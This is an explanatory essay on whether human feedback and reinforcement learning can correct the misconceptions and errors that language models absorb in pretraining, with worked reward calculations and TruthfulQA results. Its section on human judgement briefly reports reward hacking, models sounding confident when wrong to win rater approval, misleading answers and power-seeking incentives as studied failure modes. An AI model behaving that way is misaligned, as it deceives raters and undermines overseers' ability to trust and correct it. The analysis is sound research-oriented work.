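# Whether human feedback can correct the systematic errors that language models learn from text

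## How language models learn from text, and how feedback changes them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and produces new text by sampling from those probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model has picked up grammar, facts, some ability to reason, and many of the mistakes that people write down. Developers then train it further on written examples of good answers, on human judgements of its own answers, or on automatic checks such as whether a sum is correct.

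Researchers disagree about whether this further training can remove the mistakes that models learn in pretraining. Much of the disagreement depends on the objective of each stage, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers.

### Predicting the next token

Text enters the model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence or document. During training, the loss at each position is −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when p = 1, 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01. The average over the training text is the cross-entropy loss, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's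 parameters (billions of numbers, in a large model) to reduce it.

The pretraining loss does not depend on whether the text is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats pretraining as density estimation, the statistical task of matching a distribution. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. In an invented example, 70% of the passages in a corpus that address some question give a popular misconception, 20% give the truth and 10% say that nobody knows. A model that assigns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to these answers has an average loss of 0.80. A better-informed model that assigns 0.9 to the truth and 0.05 to each of the other answers has an average loss of 2.42. Pretraining therefore moves the second model towards the first.

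Two groups that developed the later training methods started from this observation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, distinguished what a model should know from what it should say. A coding assistant should recognise common programming errors so that it can correct them, but it should write code like the rare good programmers in its data. Similarly, a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

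However, the frequencies that matter are those in context. What usually follows a page of a physics textbook differs from what usually follows a horoscope. False statements also tend to appear together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked each mentioned event as certainly true or certainly false, and found that two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as independence would predict (0.0009 against 0.00044). A model that tracks whether a document has been reliable so far will therefore predict the rest of it a little better, so the loss gives some incentive to represent truth.

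That incentive looks weak. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt contained obviously true or false claims ("The Renaissance began in Japan"), but the model had to judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. One surprising truth is that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that has learned what sounds true will fail on such claims. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility, with no steady improvement. Even when a base model represents the true answer, the loss favours the false answer in any context where people usually write it.

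### Errors that better learning removes, and errors that it adds

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) separates two reasons why a model might output something false, with examples from GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812, but the correct product is 152,643. Hardly anyone has written that 1241 × 123 is 14,812, so the training text doesn't support this answer. GPT-3 had failed to generalise from the multiplications in its data, and a model that learned the same text better would make fewer such errors.

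The other example is the question of what happens when you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. A version with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The full-sized model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call this kind of answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the model's training distribution. The model gives such an answer because it has learned its text well. They reasoned that enlarging models, which lowers the loss, should make errors like 14812 rarer and imitative falsehoods more common. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful.

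The distinction is about causes, and one cannot always tell the cause from the answer. Lin and colleagues wrote many of their 817 questions by trial and error against GPT-3, and they acknowledged that it may have failed some because of odd syntax rather than a popular falsehood. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I don't know" passes, and a model could score perfectly by never answering. They therefore scored informativeness separately.

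Language models also make errors about facts that rarely appear in their training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated base model, one whose confidence matches how often it is right, will invent some facts even if every sentence in its training text is true. Minimising the cross-entropy loss tends to produce calibration. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in the sample approximates the probability that the next item will be new. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a missing one from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, one should expect the base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid this minimum error rate by saying "I don't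 know" often enough, but its output then departs from the text it was trained to match.

The same analysis found no statistical reason for errors on facts that the text repeats, or on systematic matters such as arithmetic, so the failure on 1241 × 123 was a defect of that model rather than an unavoidable error. Kalai and colleagues give a comparable example from counting letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, one. The researchers classify copied misconceptions as "garbage in, garbage out" and offer no theorem about them because they regard the mechanism as obvious.

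Whether errors in data lead to errors in the result depends on whether they are random or systematic. If a thousand people add up a long column of figures and a third of them make random mistakes, their wrong totals will scatter over hundreds of values, and the right total will still be the most common. More data reduces the effect of such errors. Systematic errors recur in the same direction. If a third of the people forget to carry, they will arrive at the same wrong total, and adding another thousand people with the same habit will only make that total more common.

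Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this contrast by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. The false solutions contained random errors in some corpora and followed one consistent false rule in others. He measured the probability the trained model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every false one his error generator could have produced. Comparing the correct solution with only one false solution would inflate the score when errors are random, because their probability is spread over many forms. A model that merely copied frequencies would score 50%.

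A model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of pairs when the errors were random. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it preferred the correct solution in 48.8% of pairs, or 49.3% when the solutions were of equal length, which amounts to no preference. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. When Krestnikov made the false rule more frequent than the correct one, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs at a ratio of 60 to 40, and in 90% at 80 to 20.

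These are small models trained on artificial problems. On the main corpus, models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth even against random errors. Models did favor the correct solution over one consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Still, the experiment isolates the problem of consistent errors. Pretraining gives truth a modest advantage over random errors but, in nearly every condition he tested, none over consistent ones.

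### From human judgements to a reward

If the text does not favour the truth, the usual candidate for correcting the model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a procedure gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In RLHF, the reward is based on human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI established the standard version when they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors selected through a screening test.

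The team began with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate answers that labellers had written by hand for about 13,000 prompts. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this step uses the same loss as pretraining. The data are different, however, and developers usually compute the loss only on the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning therefore still trains the model to imitate people, but these are people the developer has chosen.

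In the next step, the model generated several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that people are asked to compare answers rather than write more of them because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. He also warns that the preferred answer in a pair need not be correct, since it only has to be judged better than the other one, and both may be wrong. Raters' habits, such as a preference for long answers or for agreement with the user, are also easily passed on to the final model.

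The team then trained a reward model, a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. A ranking contains no numbers, so some assumption has to connect the two. The customary one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r and that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

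If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 means that raters choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' own written answers scored 0 on average.

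The reward model therefore predicts approval. Whether raters prefer true answers to false ones depends on the raters and their instructions. InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

### What training on the reward does to the probabilities

In the last step, the model answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm pushes the average score up. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the model's starting point. Without one, training would soon produce answers unlike any that the raters had compared, and the reward model's scores for those answers would be unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is also meant to keep the answers varied.

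One can write the goal as

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability / base probability), and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The notation comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which treats β as optimisation pressure, so a large β weakens the penalty and pushes the model harder towards reward. Most authors, including Ouyang and Rafailov, instead multiply the penalty by β, so a large β in their formulas keeps the new model closer to the base model. "Base model" here means whatever model the reinforcement learning starts from, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning.

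The problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": one multiplies every answer's base probability by its factor and then divides by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1. The proof takes a few lines, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) sets it out compactly. Write p for the base probabilities, q for the new ones and r for the rewards. The goal is the sum over answers of q × r − (1/β) × q × log(q/p), which one can gather into (1/β) times the sum of q × log(p × exp(βr) / q). Now let q* be the distribution that the formula gives, p × exp(βr) / Z. The goal becomes

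(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the only best solution.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists derived it again in the 2000s, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, expressing each answer's reward in terms of the ratio of its new probability to its base probability. When they put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, Z cancelled. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

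On the earlier question, where 70% of the text repeats a misconception, the base model gives the misconception a probability of 0.7, the truth 0.2 and "I don't know" 0.1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, rewards of 1 for the truth, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for the misconception describe raters who choose the truth over the misconception about 73% of the time. With β = 2, the factors are exp(2) ≈ 7.39 for the truth, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 for "I don't know" and 1 for the misconception. Multiplying the base probabilities by these factors gives 1.478, 0.272 and 0.7, and dividing each product by their total, 2.450, gives the new probabilities. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for raters who believe the misconception.

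| Answer | Base probability | Reward if raters favour the truth | New probability | Reward if raters favour the misconception | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Truth | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

With good raters, the misconception goes from being the most common answer to a minority one, although the model still gives it more than a quarter of the time. With mistaken raters, the misconception, which the text had already made likely, becomes nearly certain. More pressure strengthens both effects. At β = 5, the probability of the misconception falls to 0.02 with the good raters and rises to 0.99 with the mistaken ones. Shapira and colleagues have proved under what general conditions such amplification occurs.

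Training multiplies the odds between any two answers by exp(β × difference in reward). Here the odds of the truth against the misconception start at 2 to 7, and multiplying them by 7.39 brings them to about 2.1 to 1. The result depends on the starting odds and on the size and sign of the difference in reward, so feedback can correct a misconception only if the true answer earns a higher reward. If two answers earn the same reward, their odds do not change, however often people repeat one of them and however false it is.

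All this describes the ideal solution to the training objective. The algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, proximal policy optimisation, approaches that solution only when training runs close to convergence and the network is flexible enough to represent it. A network also shares its parameters among all questions, while the formula treats each question separately.

### Checks, outcomes and steps

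The reward in the formula need not come from people. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check: comparison with a known answer, a unit test that runs a piece of code, or a program that checks formal proofs. Lambert and his co-workers named the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made it widely known. Lambert now counts it as one of the three main parts of training after pretraining, along with supervised fine-tuning and learning from preferences. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took about 5% as much computation as pretraining its base model, and developers have since greatly increased their spending on this stage.

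A verifiable reward uses a program to check answers, so it does not depend on a rater who shares the misconception. If the reward still favours a wrong answer, the check is badly specified, as Shapira and colleagues observe. Verifiable rewards suit a narrower range of questions, because a program can check 1241 × 123 but few programs can check an account of what caused a war.

Types of feedback also differ in what they evaluate. Suppose a model calculates 1241 × 123 by adding 1241 × 100 = 124,100, 1241 × 20 = 2,482 and 1241 × 3 = 3,723, and gets 130,305. Outcome feedback evaluates only the final answer, and would mark 130,305 as wrong. Process feedback evaluates each step, and would mark the first and third products as correct and the second as wrong, since 1241 × 20 is 24,820. Language feedback would describe the error and how to fix it in words, for example by pointing out that the second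 product lacks a zero.

Outcome and process feedback can each come from people, from a program, or from a reward model trained on earlier labels. According to Lambert, an outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution will end in the right answer, and its training data contain no information about errors along the way. A process reward model learns from a label at the end of every step, commonly +1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect. Outcome labels are easy to produce when the answer is known, but they can reward a solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

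*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the case where the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula then multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so right answers keep the proportions they had in the base model. As the penalty shrinks, the solution approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. With no penalty, which some recent work recommends for long chains of reasoning, a model that keeps the full variety of right answers scores the same as one that always repeats the same right answer. Dymetman argues that real networks, which cannot match the ideal solution exactly, tend to collapse onto a few right answers as the penalty shrinks.

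Suppose the base model produces the correct answer to a hard problem with probability 0.0001. A checker gives that answer a reward of 1 and all others 0, and β is again 2. The correct answer's weight rises to 0.00074, while the wrong answers keep their total weight of 0.9999. The reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.39, as in the earlier example, but those odds started at about 1 to 10,000, so the trained model is right only about once in 1,350 attempts.

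For the correct answer to become as likely as the rest, β would have to be about 9.2. That setting is dangerous with human raters, because mistakenly giving a falsehood a reward of 1 would multiply its odds by the same factor of 10,000. With a reliable checker, such a high β is acceptable, and raising it further can in theory bring the probability of the correct answer as close to 1 as desired.

Sampling is the obstacle, because the algorithm can reinforce only answers that the model produces. In 64 attempts at this problem, the chance of even one success is about 0.6%, and if all 64 receive zero reward, an outcome reward gives no basis for preferring one to another. Training on easier problems may help, because it changes the same parameters and can make the correct answer more probable before that answer has ever been rewarded. Process feedback can also help. If the solution has four steps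 and the model gets each one right one time in ten, then about one attempt in ten has a correct first step. Process feedback can reinforce that step immediately, whereas outcome feedback can do so only after an attempt in which all four steps are correct.

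## Four views on whether feedback can correct these errors

Feedback can correct an error only if the model sometimes produces the right answer and the reward favours that answer. Researchers disagree about how often these conditions hold. Some trust human judgement to supply the right reward. Others think that pretraining has already made the model able to produce the right answers, so feedback only has to make it give them more often. Critics of RLHF doubt that people can judge the work of a capable model. A fourth group attributes the errors to the way these models learn, whatever the source of the reward. Most researchers accept parts of more than one view.

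### Feedback is the remedy

The case for feedback starts from the training objective. Training a model to imitate web text favours falsehoods such as the one about broken mirrors, so Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning on a different objective to help more than scale alone. They named reinforcement learning from human feedback as one way to do this. They saw the same fault in models that write offensive remarks or buggy code because their training text contains them.

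The argument also assumes that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Even a survey of the method's faults, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), counts this among the method's advantages.

Feedback must also be affordable, and its effects must carry over to questions that no rater has seen. Ouyang and colleagues argued that it meets both conditions. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. The model could also follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very few examples of either. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on feedback was a better investment than training a larger model. If all these premises hold, developers can train models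 to meet human judgement instead of imitating text, and the errors that imitation preserves should become rarer.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made a related argument about mathematical reasoning. Nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains a mistake, so a model learns little from being told that another attempt failed. For example, if 99 attempts in 100 fail, the label "wrong" carries about 0.014 bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. A label that places the first mistake at one of ten equally likely steps adds 3.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues knew of no simple way to automate such labels, so they paid people to write them.

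Lin and colleagues conceded that scale would fix errors such as the failed multiplication, and thought that larger models would benefit more from fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained InstructGPT towards the preferences of their contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and that usually only one contractor judged each comparison. The model still made up facts and sometimes accepted a false premise in a question. It also hedged on simple questions, and they suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility. If so, the feedback had introduced a new systematic error. They also suggested that it might be better for labellers to edit or critique answers than to compare them.

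Lightman and colleagues wrote that a system trained or guided by a reward model is "only as reliable as the reward model itself". Their labellers also had help, because they could see the correct final answer to each problem while marking the steps.

### Pretraining does the work

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version of the rival position, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style or format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for that later training. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 selected prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Human judges found its answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in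 65% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of GPT-4, also trained with RLHF, in 43%.

OpenAI reported a similar result in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. Scores on some individual exams changed more, in both directions, including a gain of 10 points on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination and a loss of about 5 points on SAT mathematics.

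The underlying argument is that a model can predict the writing of knowledgeable people only by acquiring much of what they know. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the other methods in use are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training (all the training that follows) lets the model access it. On this view, a corpus that repeats a superstition also contains refutations of it, and a model that has learned both needs only feedback that favours the refutation.

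*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the most far-reaching conclusion, that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability the model did not acquire in pretraining. If so, developers would have to improve pretraining to get a fundamentally more capable model.

Words such as "knowledge" and "capability" leave room for argument about what would count against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measurable quantity. They define the complexity of a task, at a chosen level of performance, as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that level. A program that solves 90% of grade-school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long. A program that can call on a pretrained model may be much shorter, and the difference measures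 how much information the model contains about the task:

information in the model = complexity without the model − complexity with the model.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built working programs, which give an upper limit. These contained compressed training examples, small changes to the model's parameters, or a prompt. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Pretraining made strong performance possible, but a base model typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best scores. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same scores.

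This result partly supports both sides. If a correction needs a program of several gigabytes, that is weak evidence that the base model already knew the answers, because a program that large can hold a lot of new knowledge. The measure also covers only the size of the finished program, not the work of finding it, so a correction of a few kilobytes may still have required a great deal of feedback.

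The comparisons in *LIMA* also have a weakness, because they measured which answers people liked. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task performed much better than a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 *LIMA* examples. Yet when GPT-4o judged answers to mathematics problems using the instructions from *LIMA*, it preferred those of the *LIMA*-style model, many of which were wrong. A thousand examples may therefore be enough to make answers look good without making them correct.

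Recent figures have strengthened the case for pretraining. OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the typical probability of the correct next token rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before.

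The same figures limit how much of the progress can be credited to pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. For publicly downloadable reasoning models, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that capability scores at a fixed pretraining loss rise about half as fast as the scores of the best of these models. Post-training must therefore account for a large share of the gains, even if it only makes existing knowledge usable. Loss on a company's code is also a poor measure of whether a model repeats superstitions.

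### Human judgement is too fallible

A reward model predicts approval, so when raters can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, it gives high scores to answers that look right. As models take on harder work, people will be unable to judge a growing share of answers unaided. Correcting those answers will require automatic checks or raters with better tools.

Most of the premises come from Casper and colleagues. They sorted the problems of RLHF by the stage at which they arise, and divided them into tractable problems, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which require a method other than RLHF. They class 13 problems as tractable and 10 as fundamental, and the table summarizes all 23. The "policy" is the model that reinforcement learning trains, and "reward hacking" means earning a high reward without doing what people wanted.

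| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Unrepresentative, biased or malicious raters; careless mistakes; missing information; biased selection of examples | Tasks too hard to judge; answers that mislead raters; trade-offs between cost and quality and between rich and efficient feedback |
| Reward model | Difficult and expensive evaluation | Values that no reward function captures well; one function for a diverse society; wrong generalisation from correct labels; reward hacking |
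| Policy | Unstable optimisation; vulnerability to attack; biases from the base model; loss of variety | Failures in new situations despite correct rewards; incentives to seek power |
| Reward model and policy together | Shifts in the data as both change; overfitting to an outdated reward model | None |

They call the boundary soft, and where it falls matters for imitative falsehoods. They list common misconceptions under careless mistakes, on the tractable side. A rater with time and a good reference work can find out that broken mirrors do not bring bad luck, so this placement supports the view that feedback can correct such errors. But it is optimistic when most raters share the misconception. Hiring more such raters would not help, and someone has to notice that the raters are wrong before anyone can train or replace them.

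Errors on hard tasks are among the fundamental problems. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. They also warn that models can learn to sound confident when they are wrong, because confident answers win approval.

Comparisons can mislead even when raters honestly report what they see. In an example from the survey, one kind of answer is worth 1, and the rater always recognises this. Another kind is worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it worthless. The rater will choose the first kind in 60% of comparisons, although the rater's own estimates of the second kind average 4. The Bradley–Terry formula would then score the less valuable kind about 0.41 higher, and reinforcement learning would favour it. An unusual but correct proof could lose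 to a familiar-looking one in this way.

The proposed replacements also have limits. For questions that no program can check, an AI assistant can point out flaws to a rater or give the feedback itself. Casper and colleagues note that people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases in three experiments, and that the assistant must itself be trustworthy. The two fundamental problems they list for the policy can arise even when every reward is correct. They recommend combining several safety measures that fail in different ways, a more cautious conclusion than relying on automatic checks for correction.

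### The learning method is at fault

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel treats intelligence as sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent. He estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more efficient than today's models. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that the models' efficiency in training may hardly have changed.

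Patel sees reinforcement learning as another way to produce data, in which a checker selects good attempts for the model to learn from. The model must already have some chance of reaching a correct solution, so companies also pay experts to demonstrate each skill, even formatting Word documents. In Patel's view, more text and more of the current kind of feedback both give a model more practice, but neither explains why each new skill takes so much practice.

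Patel finds indirect support in the short gap between open models and the best closed ones, which he puts at four months. Competitors can get training data by querying a public model, but they cannot copy its developer's training techniques this way. He argues that catching up would be harder if the techniques mattered most. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes likewise holds that brains can do things that no current algorithm can do with the same data. His critics attribute much of the difference to what people already know when they start a task.

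Patel grants that wasteful training can still be profitable, because a developer can train a model on common office tasks at great expense and spread the cost over billions of uses. His argument applies more directly to failures of reasoning than to misconceptions. People learn efficiently, yet the mistaken belief about mirrors came from them. An efficient learner might pick up a falsehood from fewer repetitions, but it might also drop it after one good explanation, where current models may need many examples.

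### Which combinations are consistent

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using "correct" for two different changes. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes an accessible behaviour more likely, from creation, which extends the set of behaviours the model can reach. Neither is tied to a single training method. Supervised fine-tuning on excellent demonstrations may teach a model something it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the base model may only make existing behaviours more likely.

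Eliciting what a model learned in pretraining is often enough to correct a popular misconception, because the true answer is usually somewhere in the corpus and the model only has to be trained to favor it. The view that pretraining supplies the truth is therefore compatible with the view that human feedback is the way to bring it out. The two conflict only in their stronger forms. The training objective would not need to change if larger models came to favor the truth without feedback, and pretraining would not limit a model's abilities if feedback could create new ones.

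A developer can also consistently trust human raters on some questions and doubt them on others. For example, it can ask well-informed people to judge claims about health and use a proof checker for mathematics. But the view that unaided raters are sufficient for every task contradicts the view that some tasks are beyond their judgement.

Patel and *Continually self-improving AI* agree that post-training depends heavily on what the model can already do. *Continually self-improving AI* treats this dependence as a reason to improve pretraining, while Patel sees the need to cover every skill with data as the defect itself. Someone who accepts Patel's view can still expect RLHF to remove many misconceptions, though laboriously, while doubting that it will ever make models learn as people do.

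Six factual questions remain between these positions:

- Do models stop repeating the errors in their text as they grow and train on more of it? If they do, the argument for changing the objective loses its main premise.
- Did human feedback make answers truer, or did it mainly make them more pleasing to raters?
- Can raters see the mistakes they are supposed to penalise, and how much do tools and assistants help them?
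- Which feedback improves mathematical reasoning? If automatic checks of final answers work as well as human labels on every step, there is less reason to pay for the labels.
- Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability, or does it select solutions that the base model could already produce?
- Does teaching explain why people learn from so little data? If explanations and corrections account for much of the difference, richer feedback might give models some of the same advantage. If they account for little, Patel's doubts about feedback become harder to answer.

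## Do larger corpora and larger models outgrow the errors in their text?

Larger models make fewer mistakes on most tests, but Lin and colleagues expected them to repeat popular falsehoods more often and built TruthfulQA to test this.

### Misconceptions and model size

Lin and colleagues wrote the 817 questions, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracies. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely, put them to the largest GPT-3 several times, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380 that they expected people and models to get wrong, and kept these without testing them on GPT-3. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 wrongly answered that it can help.

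The human score of 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet and a suggested two minutes for each. Some of that person's errors may be disagreements with the answer key, since a second outsider disagreed with it on 7 of 100 questions. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions. With the default prompt, a short list of trivia questions and answers, it was truthful on 20%.

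Most of the gain from the better prompt came from uninformative answers. The share of informative answers fell from 98% to 63%, and the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, compared with 87% for the human. The distinction between true answers and answers that are also informative matters for the effect of model size too. The table gives percentages under the default prompt for GPT-3 and for GPT-Neo/J, a similar family of models with a different training corpus.

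| Model | Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 125 million | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 1.3 billion | 37.9 | 74.5 | 16.2 |
| GPT-Neo/J | 2.7 billion | 40.0 | 78.9 | 21.9 |
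| GPT-Neo/J | 6 billion | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 |

Truthfulness falls with size in both families, but the share of informative answers that were true (last column) does not. For GPT-3, that share was between 19% and 22% at every size. The small models scored better largely because they gave fewer informative answers, so these figures alone do not show that a larger model has learned more falsehoods. A multiple-choice version of the test leaves less room for noncommittal answers. It adds up the probability a model assigns to the true and false reference answers and measures the share that goes to the true ones. The larger models did worse on this version too, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

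Lin and colleagues also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage by removing many questions that it could answer. On the 380 questions they did not filter this way, raters' average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, then rose to 0.284 for the largest. The filtering may therefore explain the last step of the decline, but not the rest.

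To check whether odd phrasing caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in questions, keeping their form but turning them into plain trivia or common sense. On these matched controls, larger models were more truthful in every model family. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. GPT-Neo/J also became less truthful with size on the original questions, although nobody had chosen them to make it fail. These checks make wording an unlikely explanation for most of the errors. The researchers concede that weaknesses tied to meaning are harder to rule out. For example, a model might tend to accept whatever a question presupposes, even where its training text contains no such falsehood.

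Other groups soon tested newer models. Anthropic had trained one to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. InstructGPT had learned from human feedback, and WebGPT could search the web. For Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, DeepMind had filtered the pretraining corpus more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. All four beat the original GPT-3, and on the multiple-choice version the largest Anthropic, Gopher and InstructGPT models again improved with size, but very slowly. A straight-line extrapolation put an InstructGPT model with 10^20 parameters at 48%, compared with 95% for a human, though Lin and colleagues warned against relying on a line through three points.

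Size alone did not produce the reversal. Without its built-in prompt, Anthropic's model became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. Gopher is the only case where the reported change was in the pretraining corpus, which suggests that better-chosen text can help. A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described the base model as only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5. Later scores warrant some caution because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and may appear in models' training data.

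### A forecast about mathematics

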